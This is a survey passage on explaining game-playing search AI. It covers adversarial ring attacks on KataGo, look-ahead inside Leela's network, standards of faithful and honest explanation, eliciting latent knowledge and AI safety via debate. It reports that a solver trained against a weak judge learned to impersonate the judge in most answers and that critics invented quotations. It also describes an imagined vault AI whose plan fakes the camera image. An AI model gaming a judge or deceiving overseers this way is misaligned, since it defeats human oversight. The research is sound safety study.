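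A different network's predictions can sometimes reveal uncertainty that the program's own predictions miss. In the games KataGo lost, the opponent's predictions changed more gradually than KataGo's and were less confident. The difference was greater with an earlier opponent, which led KataGo, playing without search, to end the game too soon. KataGo predicted that it would win by 134.5 points on average when it was one move away from losing by 86. The opponent's network predicted the result almost exactly, so a neural network can judge such positions correctly. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo had rarely encountered these positions in training.

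They also looked inside KataGo's network, comparing a position that contains a ring with one where changing a single stone breaks the ring. The network's responses were similar up to layer 25 and differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Later training against such attacks changed the same channels. The researchers did not alter the channels to see whether the judgement changed, so this is a correlation, but it suggests looking for the cause in those channels, which no record of the search includes.

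### Attempts to repair the judgement

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but after further training Wang and colleagues got it back to 47% against 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then examined three defences. One was KataGo's training on ring positions, which by then had gone on much longer. Another alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the board differently from KataGo's. They trained new attackers against each:

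| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account by FAR.AI, the research group behind the work. The defences made attacks harder, and each defended program got better at beating the attackers it had trained on. All the attackers in the table still exploit rings, though the shapes differ slightly. These differences hardly matter to a human player, so the programs seem to have learned particular examples rather than the general idea. The new program failed too, which shows that the weakness isn't peculiar to KataGo's type of network.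 Tseng and colleagues consider training by self-play a likely cause but did not test an alternative.

The rates depend on who is attacking, so surviving one attacker does not show that a program judges rings correctly, whereas a proof would. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes programs that construct a solution tree, the kind of strategy tree introduced earlier for alpha-beta search, to settle whether a group of stones can survive. Each branch of such a proof has to end in a result that follows from the rules, not in a network's estimate. The 83 solved problems the study analyses are local questions in which most of the board is irrelevant. Nobody can yet produce such proofs for a whole game of Go.

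### Calculation before the first simulation

In these games the network's error was too widespread for the search to correct. The tree can also omit useful calculation, because a network may have looked several moves ahead before the search begins.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the Leela Chess Zero network that produces the priors. They switched off the tree search, so the network took one position and immediately gave a probability for each move. It still plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. The network is a transformer with a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information it stores at each square.

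They began with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move. They kept the 22,500 that this network solves and a smaller one does not, since these are the likeliest to require calculation. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. If the network calculates this line, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. Three experiments support that:

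- *Swapping information.* The researchers replaced the values stored for one square with those from a slightly altered position. At the square where the third half-move lands (h4 in the example), this typically reduced the probability of the correct first move as much as a fall from 50% to 13%. Most other squares mattered far less.
- *Cutting a connection.* One component in layer 12 passes information between squares through 4,096 weights. Setting to zero the single weight that links the third half-move's square to the first's had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. In more than 10% of puzzles, the reduction was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.
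- *Reading out the move.* A probe, a small model trained to extract one piece of information from a network's internal values, identified the square of the third half-move with 92% accuracy. On a network with random weights it managed 15%.

The probe shows only that the information is present, but the first two experiments show that the network uses it. Together they are strong evidence of some look-ahead in these puzzles, though the puzzles are a narrow selection. In 83% of them the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by accepting a sacrifice, and the effects are weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, and they cannot describe the method it uses.

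A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found signs of the fifth and seventh half-moves too. The probe becomes less accurate for more distant moves, and the seventh seems near the limit. The study also reports evidence that the network considers more than one branch.

This makes a low prior harder to interpret. An unvisited sacrifice may have a prior of 0.01% because the network computed the refutation, or because sacrifices of that type usually failed in training. The tree stores the same number in both cases. The search found no evidence against the sacrifice, but the network may have found some. The experiments don't show how often the network computes such refutations, because they trace the line behind a correct move and not the reasons for rejecting a wrong one.

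### Winning moves that the last layer drops

The same network sometimes ranks the right move first in an earlier layer but outputs a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the top-ranked move after each of its 15 layers by passing the intermediate values to the output stage and leaving out what the remaining layers would add. Play improves with depth, and the last layer alone adds about 600 Elo. But in 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first and the full network output another. By similar criteria, the network solved 23,601.

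In 87% of these "forgotten puzzles" the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaces it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and still found look-ahead, though the effects were somewhat smaller. In 97% of cases, the network also evaluates the position after the correct move as better than the position after the move it prefers.

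They attribute the change to a learned preference for safe play. When they shifted the network's internal values to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that caution plays a part, but puzzles generally reward aggression. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same shift solved 62% of the forgotten puzzles and also 34% of those that no layer had solved. Some of the recovery may therefore come from bolder play rather than from restoring an answer the network already had.

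When the researchers ran the kind of tree search used to train Leela, it corrected nearly all of these choices. On average, 93% of visits went to the winning move. In one of their examples, the network gives the winning move a probability of 5.8%, although it had preferred that move in an earlier layer. A viewer who saw the 5.8% prior beside 93% of the visits would naturally but wrongly conclude that the search had discovered a move the network overlooked, even though both figures are accurate. Getting a system to report what it represents internally but does not express in its output is a research problem known as eliciting latent knowledge.

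### Concepts behind the moves

Look-ahead still concerns particular moves, which a tree could in principle record. Networks also appear to use general ideas that a tree cannot record. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) summarises two examples. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. They detected the advantage of having both bishops most clearly late in training, in the middle and later layers. Because this result comes from probes, it shows that AlphaZero represents the concept but not how much the concept affects its play. More recently, Litman examined a single component that suppresses aimless knight moves in Maia-3, a small chess network. In a search guided by such a network, the only trace of that component would be low priors for certain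 knight moves.

Probes of this kind can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) sets out to extract ideas from AlphaZero that strong players may not have, and to teach those ideas through puzzles. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves its bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The grandmaster in the study had moved the bishop straight to e3. Both routes lead to the same position with Black to move, except that AlphaZero's leaves the pawn on h6.

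A search tree can show this difference exactly, along with a value for each position, but not why the pawn is worse on h6. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster explained that the pawn on h6 makes Black's plan of advancing the f-pawn less attractive and gives White a target for an attack with the g-pawn. The explanation is convincing as chess, but it is the grandmaster's, and AlphaZero may have valued the position for other reasons.

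The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of four positions before training on puzzles for this concept, and in two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues only "speculate" that the concept is learnable, and their caution is justified, because a player with a constant 25% chance on each puzzle would produce a result at least that good about one time in twelve. Even a clear improvement would show only that people can learn something useful from the network's internals. It is harder to establish that the concept they learned is the one that produced the move.

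## Accuracy, faithfulness, completeness and honesty

The grandmaster's point about the pawn on h6 could be good chess and still have nothing to do with why AlphaZero preferred the position. An explanation can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to keep four standards apart:

- An explanation is *accurate* if every statement in it is true.
- It is *faithful* if the reasons it gives are the ones that in fact produced the choice.
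- It is *complete* if it contains everything that a stated purpose requires, such as checking the choice.
- It is *honest* if it does not leave a reasonable hearer with a false belief that the record of the search could have corrected.

The stalemate line from the promotion study is accurate, but it is unfaithful as an explanation of an engine that looked up the draw in a table.

A faithful explanation can omit that two moves were nearly tied. Suppose an AlphaZero-type program gives A 402 of its 800 simulations and B 398, and plays A. "A had the most visits" is faithful, because the program chose A by comparing visit counts. But a listener wouldn't learn from it that the program would have played B if three of A's simulations had gone to B instead.

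A full copy of the same tree includes everything the program stored. With 35 legal moves in each of 800 positions and four numbers for each move, it contains 112,000 numbers. A person reading one number a second would need 31 hours to finish and would probably learn very little.

True statements can also create a false impression. Philosophers illustrate this with a reference letter that mentions only a student's excellent English and regular attendance, which leads the reader to conclude that the student is weak. A search tool misleads in a similar way if it reports that the program keeps its queen in 95% of simulations after move A, but omits that the figure for move B is 97%. The user will take the queen's safety as a reason for A.

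### Testing whether a stated reason mattered

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They write about language software, but the distinction applies just as well to search. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, which they suggest may be the worst case, the judge may rely on reasons that had no influence on the prediction.

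They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the program well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't prove faithfulness either. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and perform better, although the highlighted text played no part in any answer.

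Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumptions behind these tests without endorsing them. One assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. Plain minimax and alpha-beta are a counterexample. They choose the same move if they try moves in the same order and break ties alike, but in the nine-leaf example minimax rejects B because its value is −9, while alpha-beta rejects it after establishing only that its value is at most 2, so faithful explanations of the two programs must differ.

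Another kind of test removes the evidence that an explanation cites and checks whether the decision changes, or keeps only that evidence and checks whether the decision survives. This is easy to do with a minimax tree. Suppose the explanation for rejecting B is that B2 costs a queen. A is worth 3 throughout:

| Replies to B left in the tree | Worth of B | Move played |
|---|---|---|
| B1, B2 and B3 | −9 | A |
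| B1 and B3 | 2 | A |
| B2 and B3 | −9 | A |
| B2 only | −9 | A |
| B3 only | 6 | B |

Either B1 or B2 alone is enough to reject B, so a tester who removed only one of them would wrongly conclude that it didn't matter. Tests of this kind often assume that each piece of evidence contributes independently. That assumption fails in game trees because a move may have several refutations and any one of them is enough to reject it, so a tester has to remove refutations in combination.

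Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation method to pass every test, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They propose grading faithfulness by task or by type of input. For a principal variation, the grade should also fall with depth, since the program has searched the later moves so little.

### What completeness requires

Completeness depends on what the hearer wants to do. Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, lists three uses of an explanation: disputing a decision, finding faults in the program, and taking advice from it. For a program that searches, similar purposes lead to very different lists:

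| Purpose | What the explanation has to contain |
|---|---|
| Reproducing the choice | The final figure for every legal move, and the rule for choosing, including how it breaks ties |
| Checking the choice | Answers to every reply that matters, reasons against the rejected moves, and evaluations that the reader has grounds to trust |
| Deciding whether to follow it | How close the alternatives are, how thoroughly the program examined them, and how bad the bad outcomes are |

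Thirty-five visit counts and the rule "play the most visited move" are all a reader needs to reproduce AlphaZero's choice of move. Reproducing the whole search would also require the network, the settings and any random numbers the program used. The counts and the rule don't help anyone check whether the move loses a piece. A player who only wants to know whether to follow the advice may need two or three facts, and the most useful might be that the program's second choice is just as good.

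### Three premises for trusting an explanation

The designer of a search explainer could defend it with this argument:

1. The program computed its choice from the tree.
2. The explanation quotes the tree correctly.
3. Nothing that the explanation omits would change the hearer's judgement.

So the explanation is an honest and adequate report.

The first two premises do not guarantee faithfulness. "The program played A because A can lead to 5" satisfies both, since minimax used the tree and the 5 is in it. But A is worth 3 because of A2, and would be worth 3 even without the 5. Someone who learned this would reject the stated reason, so the argument needs its third premise to rule out this explanation.

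The best argument that the program computed its choice from the tree is that the last step is simple arithmetic. Anyone with the saved tree and the selection rule can repeat it, and if the result differs from the move played, either the record or the stated rule is wrong. There is no comparable check on the reasons a language model writes after choosing a move.

The main objection is that the arithmetic is only the last step, and repeating it does not test the network's judgements that went into it. Other influences lie outside the tree, such as an opening book, or a clock that ended the search just before another move took the lead. If moves A and B finish with 400 visits each, the faithful reason for playing A may be that the program lists it first. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that a method is "inherently interpretable" without verifying it. Researchers had considered this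 true of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the words in its input, until later studies cast doubt on it. Still, for a program that chooses from the saved tree, this premise is true of the final step, and a tool could repeat the calculation every time.

*The explanation quotes the tree correctly.* Ordinary code can guard against errors here by copying and checking every figure, which would have caught the contradictory risks in the answer Lu and colleagues printed.

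The objection is that explanations also contain words, which can't be copied from the tree as numbers can. One template in the tool by Baier and Kaisers reads "I'm pretty sure we are winning here". The tree supports a high average, but whether that justifies being sure depends on how reliable the evaluations are. Labels cause a similar problem. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* discusses language systems built from named modules, where a module may not do what its name suggests. A search tool might likewise report that "the knight is safe" in 90% of simulations when it has only checked that nobody captures the knight before the simulation stops. The premise is therefore easy to meet for numbers, but it holds for words only if the designer defines them and the hearer understands the definitions.

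*Nothing that the explanation omits would change the hearer's judgement.* Most of a search tree is irrelevant to any given question. Someone deciding between two sensible moves doesn't need the simulations that began by giving away the queen, and in a forced mate a single line can be enough. But the designer has to guess what the hearer will use the explanation for, and the hearer can't see what is missing. The premise therefore has to be checked case by case.

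### Putting the omitted fact back

An omission is harmful if adding the missing fact would change what a competent listener concludes or does. Whether an omission is harmful depends on what the explanation is for.

In the near-tie between A (402 visits) and B (398 visits), if both moves also have similar averages, a player with no preference loses nothing by not knowing about B. But a player who understands the positions after B much better would probably switch to it if told about it. A short clause about B would be enough, so there is little reason to leave it out.

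Averages can hide a rare but large loss. Suppose a planner simulates two routes for a van carrying medical samples that spoil after two hours:

| Route | Typical time | Bad case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 minutes in 98% of simulations | 300 minutes in 2% | 45.2 minutes |
| South | 46 minutes in all simulations | none | 46 minutes |

A planner that minimises average time picks the northern route. The explanation "North takes 45 minutes on average and South takes 46" is accurate, faithful and enough to reproduce the choice. But a dispatcher who knew that some northern trips take five hours, spoiling one load in fifty, might well choose the southern route. A standard deviation, here about 36 minutes, would show that travel times vary, but the dispatcher needs the share of simulated trips that take over two hours. A tree that stores only averages may not contain that share, so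 the designer has to decide before the search to keep it.

Omitting a known risk is different from failing to find it. If the planner had run only 100 independent simulations, it would have had a 13% chance of never encountering a delay that happens 2% of the time. If it never encountered the delay, an explanation that left it out would be mistaken but not dishonest. In chess or Go, the share of simulations that go badly does not give the probability of a bad result, because a good opponent may be certain to play a reply that appears in only 2% of them.

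The easiest omission to overlook is that the search hardly examined a rejected move. If A got 640 visits, B 120 and the other 33 moves between one and three each, "The program considered all 35 moves and preferred A" is true, but most people would take it to mean that the program had evidence against all the others. Leaving moves out is no better because, as Lu and colleagues point out, users then cannot tell whether a missing action was unavailable, underexplored or ignored.

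A program may be right to give a move few visits. *Explainable Search*, a position paper by Baier and Kaisers (2020) that shares its title with the SameGame study, describes a student who asks why a program's suggestion is so timid. The student could capture a queen, but that leads to an obviously bad exchange, and a program with good chess knowledge spends no time on it. The best explanation then concerns a branch that the search rightly avoided. Baier and Kaisers also warn that even if extra search later shows that the student was right, the original decision to look elsewhere may have been sensible for a program with limited time.

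### When the favourite changes during the search

The final statistics can also hide a late change of mind, meaning that the search drops a favourite after finding something new. In the invented example below, B leads after 6,000 simulations. The search then finds a strong reply, B7, and turns to A:

| Move | Visits after 6,000 | Average | Visits after 10,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,300 | 0.38 | 5,100 | 0.38 |
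| B | 4,500 | 0.40 | 4,650 | 0.36 |
| All others | 200 | – | 250 | – |

A and B end with almost equal visits and values, but the last 150 simulations through B averaged −0.80, so B probably loses. B's average is still close to A's because it includes 4,500 earlier results, from before the search explored B7 much. The expected line after B probably doesn't show the problem either, because it follows the most visited reply, and B7 has far fewer visits than the reply the search previously favored.

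An honest attempt to report a near-tie would make matters worse here. "B could very well be equal" fits the final averages but leaves out the history, which changes the judgement completely. A player who prefers B might act on the statement and lose.

Keeping some of that history would take little storage, since visCounts and averages for 35 moves, saved ten times during the search, come to 700 numbers. The tool would still need to decide which changes to report, because the lead can switch back and forth between two equal moves for no interesting reason. With a scatter of 0.5, the average of 150 independent results has a standard error of about 0.04, so a fall from 0.40 to −0.80 is far too large to be chance, while a fall from 0.40 to 0.37 could be.

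Baier and Kaisers want programs to point out such surprises and explain both why the network first misjudged the move and what the search found that makes the position special. The search can explain only what it found. They also describe changes from one move to the next, as when a student asks why the plan has changed from putting pressure on a rook to fighting for the centre. Answering that requires the tree from an earlier turn, which many programs have already discarded.

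### Does selection mislead only when its rule is hidden or biased?

A defender can reply that every explanation selects what to include. A chess teacher explaining a move also leaves out nearly everything, and nobody calls the teacher dishonest. On this view, selection misleads only if the rule behind it is hidden or favours the chosen move. A principal variation would be acceptable because its rule, to follow the most visited move, is public and applies in the same way whatever the program plays.

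The reply is right about bias. Baier and Kaisers write that a good explanation of d3 over b4 "provides arguments for d3 and against b4". A tool that selected reasons this way could justify almost any move. Suppose it compares two moves on 20 independent features and shows three that favour the chosen one. If the moves are equally good, about ten features will favour each. Even if each feature has only a 30% chance of favouring the chosen move, at least three will do so about 96% of the time, so the user would usually see three true reasons for a worse move. Baier and Kaisers' own tool is less prone to this because it compares moves on a set of scenarios fixed in advance.

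A developer can look for this bias by asking the tool to explain the rejected move as if the program had played it. If that explanation is just as convincing, the original one is no evidence that the program chose well.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* makes a related distinction between a summary, selected before anyone knows the decision, and evidence, selected afterwards to support it. Both can be legitimate, but a reader who mistakes evidence for a summary will trust it too much. The paper proposes that a program first decide, then select evidence, then verify that the selected part alone leads to the same decision. For a search tree, that would mean keeping only the cited branches and choosing again. This check is useful, but a biased selection can pass it. In the nine-leaf example, a tool answering "why A and not C?" could keep only the reply to A that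 is best for the program (worth 5) and the reply to C that is worst for it (worth −5). The program would still choose A, but the gap between the moves would look larger than it is.

The reply is wrong to treat a public and neutral rule as sufficient. The rule "Show the average time of each route" is public and neutral, but it hides the five-hour delay. "Show only the best move" hides every near-tie. A hearer who knows the rule knows that something is missing, but not whether it matters. Whether an explanation misleads therefore depends on its effect as well as its rule, and a fixed rule should have exceptions for facts that would change the hearer's decision.

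### Can a display rule be dishonest?

A display rule has no intentions, so "dishonest" seems like the wrong word for it. *Lying and Deception* gives the standard philosophical definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. By this definition, a selection of true information is not a lie, whoever makes it. Deception is broader, but *Lying, deception, and related concepts* still defines it, roughly, as intentionally causing false beliefs.

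Other definitions are wider. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts misleading true statements as deception, along with deliberately withholding information so that someone draws a false conclusion. He adds that deception "can be inadvertent". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), it is disputed whether keeping someone from a true belief is enough to count as deception. The dispatcher's case falls under that question, because the average keeps the dispatcher from learning that the northern route is unsafe, without any claim that it is safe.

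The people behind the rule do have intentions. A designer who displays averages without thinking about rare delays misleads the dispatcher by accident. If dispatchers complain and the company leaves the display as it is, that is dishonest in the ordinary sense, because someone now knows what the display makes people believe.

Some cases fall between accident and intent. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* discusses what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, or speech that is indifferent to the truth. A company would be doing this if it tested many wordings and kept whichever got the best ratings. Readers in the SameGame study rated a deceptive explanation above several honest ones, so such a procedure could easily select a deceptive one too. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue because the user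 wants to understand the decision, but the system is built to persuade.

The definition of honesty at the start of this section leaves out intent because the dispatcher's samples spoil whether or not the explanation was meant to mislead. Intent matters for deciding whom to blame, but a hearer deciding whether to rely on an explanation needs to know what false beliefs it is likely to cause.

### What a system knows and what a person would believe

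An explanation can be dishonest in this sense only if the record contains the information needed to correct it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies a harder case, in which the missing fact is somewhere inside a trained model but not in any record a person can read.

Their example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system controls its locks, doors and other machinery. A learned predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the security camera will show. People judge whether the forecast video looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for the sequence with the best score. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the forecast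 video would still look perfect.

To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must in some way have represented the fake or the picture. The obvious remedy is to train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal values. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the training uses those. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

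- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. It reports what a person should believe.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. It reports what a person would believe.

They agree whenever people judge correctly, as people do throughout the training data, but disagree about the hidden fake, where the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

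Christiano and colleagues consider many ways to favour the direct translator and find a possible failure for each. One method is to penalise complicated reporters, because a human simulator must contain a model of how people interpret evidence, whereas a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, and could become more complicated than the human simulator if the predictor is large enough. Another method is to have a person plan the tampering and then label the result, since the planner knows things an observer would miss. But a reporter could then learn to imitate a very thorough human observer, and would still fail on tricks that no human understands.

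These arguments identify possible failures without measuring how often they occur. The report looks for a method that works even in the worst case, so one plausible failure rules a method out. In 2021 its authors hoped for significant progress within a year. EleutherAI's undated project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, still describes the problem as having no surefire solution.

A readable search tree eases the problem to different degrees, depending on what its nodes contain:

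| System | What a reader sees at each node | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chess or Go program with built-in rules | The exact position | Why the network evaluates it as it does |
| The Tug of War agent | A predicted state, which may be impossible | Why the model predicts it |
| MuZero | Statistics and an unreadable internal code | What the code represents |
| SmartVault | A predicted camera image | Whether the image shows what is really in the room |

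In chess, nobody can fake the board, and a reader can check what follows a move by playing it out. The SmartVault's search could also show every action sequence, video and score, but readers would see a diamond on its pedestal in both the safe plan and the disastrous one, because the video can be faked.

A program can evaluate a position wrongly without having latent knowledge of the right answer. For a clear failure, Christiano and colleagues require that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows better. KataGo's confidence in its doomed ring of stones probably fails the last condition, since nothing suggests that the network had detected the danger. The chess puzzles in which Leela's network ranks the winning move first in an earlier layer are closer to a clear failure, although no one had asked the network a question.

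Unlike the SmartVault, the tree provides a correct answer that doesn't depend on human judgement. Suppose someone trains a reporter to explain a chess program and asks why the program rejected C. A human simulator would answer that C drops a piece, because a strong player would think so. If C had only four visits and none of them reached the losing reply, the record shows that this answer is wrong. A developer could generate millions of such questions and penalise every answer that the tree contradicts.

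That would help with questions about the search, but not necessarily with questions about the network. A reporter could learn to look up visit counts when the tree contains the answer and to simulate a human when it doesn't. It would pass every test based on the tree, but its explanation of why the network rates a position highly would still be the one a strong player would expect.

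## Letting an opponent choose the line

Since a reader can't see what an explanation leaves out, one remedy is to let someone with the opposite interest choose what to show. In the nine-leaf example, a person defending B can show the reply B1, worth 2, while a challenger shows B2, worth −9. Each shows a single line, but only the challenger's gives B's minimax value, because the reply that makes B look worst is the one minimax selects.

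### Debate as a test of a line

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases a method for supervising AI systems on this idea. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements in a zero-sum debate. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and his co-authors say this claim has to be tested in each setting.

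Their model for this is Go, where a novice can't tell whether a move AlphaZero recommends is any good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply with the best countermove it finds, and the two copies can play on until the game ends and the novice can count the score. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) similarly treats any two-player zero-sum game as a debate about who wins, but acknowledges that few problems come in that form.

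Suppose the claim is that White wins after move A. The argument that one line can test it goes as follows:

1. If the claim is true, White has a winning answer to every reply. A defender who knows these answers reaches a won position whatever the challenger plays.
2. If the claim is false, Black has a reply that avoids the loss, and another after each later White move. A challenger who knows these replies reaches a position that White hasn't won.
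3. Anyone who knows the rules can check the moves and the final position.
4. Between perfect players, the result of one line therefore settles the claim for the whole tree.

To test whether A is the *best* move, the challenger must also be allowed to propose a move the program rejected, which the program must then refute. If the challenger can raise both kinds of objection, one line can replace the 84,525 endpoints needed to justify the choice in the earlier six-half-move calculation.

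When the players are imperfect, the line is only evidence about the claim, and its strength depends on how well the challenger finds refutations. Suppose a reader initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being false, and the defender always wins when it is true. If the challenger finds an existing refutation 90% of the time, a line that the defender wins lowers that chance to $0.05/0.55 \approx 9\%$. If the challenger finds one only 10% of the time, the same line lowers it only to $0.45/0.95 \approx 47\%$.

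### What the theory assumes

Irving and colleagues also prove which questions debate could settle in principle. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means it can do only a practical amount of checking. On its own, this judge can answer only questions it can solve itself. With one adviser, it can also answer questions whose solution comes with a proof short enough to check. With two perfect debaters, it can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a practical amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

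For example, Alice states how many primes there are below a million and gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have strictly opposed aims and always find the best move, however much calculation that takes. It also assumes that the judge follows a fixed rule without error and that the debate ends after a practical number of steps. A finished game of chess or Go easily meets the condition on the judge, because the rules decide the result, but no program always finds the best move in a full game.

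*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which one side writes down every step of a computation and the other points to one faulty step. For a computation with a million steps, the judge has to read only about 23 bits. With a search tree, the program would publish the value of every position, and a challenger would name one that doesn't follow from the values below it. This would catch faulty arithmetic, which ordinary code can also catch, but not a bad evaluation at a leaf.

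Irving and colleagues tested debate in one small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few random pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Both chose their pixels using Monte Carlo tree search, with 10,000 simulations per move.

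| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, liar can change its answer | Honest side wins, liar commits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the gain depends on committing to a claim in advance. A search explainer should likewise state its claim, such as "A is worth at least 3", before the challenger picks a reply. The experiment compares chosen pixels with random ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of opposition. An honest helper choosing all the pixels might have done just as well, but the judge would have had to know that the helper was honest.

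### Why a principal variation is a weaker test

In a principal variation, one program chooses the moves for both sides, using the same network and search. If it overlooks the opponent's strongest reply, the line omits the move a challenger would need. The line also usually ends at an evaluation rather than a finished game.

A game between two copies of AlphaZero removes some of these weaknesses. Each copy runs a new search on its turn, so the tenth move no longer rests on a handful of visits, and the rules decide the result. But the copies share a network. If KataGo wrongly evaluates a large ring of stones as safe, a second KataGo probably does too and is unlikely to attack it. The opponent that Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo by attacking such rings, although it loses to human amateurs. A challenger therefore needs to be good at finding the particular flaw, which general playing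 strength doesn't guarantee.

### Unequal skill and shared training

A defender much stronger than the challenger may win with a false claim. Irving and colleagues suggest giving both sides the same network weights, which makes them about equally strong but also gives them the same blind spots. In chess, an easy alternative is to let a different type of engine choose the replies. An alpha-beta engine is good at finding the short traps that Monte Carlo averages can hide. Its line would be evidence about the position, but not about why the first program chose its move.

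In experiments with language models, the challenger's skill relative to the judge also mattered. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge solutions to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. They scored the judges with a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five pairings, the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points under the main prompts. In the other two, the score changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could be chance. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

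They also found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This result may not carry over to chess, where a refutation often becomes clear only several moves later.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested opponents with shared weights. They trained one language model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. They compared this with training the solver alone against the same judge, and with training on the correct answers:

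| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Solver and judge | 72.6% |
| Solver, critic and judge | 74.7% |
| Solver with correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. More importantly, accuracy with the critic held up as training continued. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or a critic.

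So opposition can help even when both sides share weights. But these critics argued to win, whether or not they were right. In early runs they overwhelmed the judge with long critiques, until Kenton and colleagues limited the length. With a weakened judge, they made up quotations. A challenger in chess can't cheat this way, because anyone can check whether a move is legal.

Human judges may also struggle with arguments in prose. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, before and after seeing a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition, where a single AI expert defended one answer and responded to questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

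Guessing would give 50%, so even the debate result is modest. The study had 507 participants across five experiments, but the percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people for these two conditions. If that is right, the final gap of about 9 points has a standard error of nearly 8. The evidence that debate corrects some mistaken beliefs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it works better than a single expert. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

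### When nobody can find the flaw

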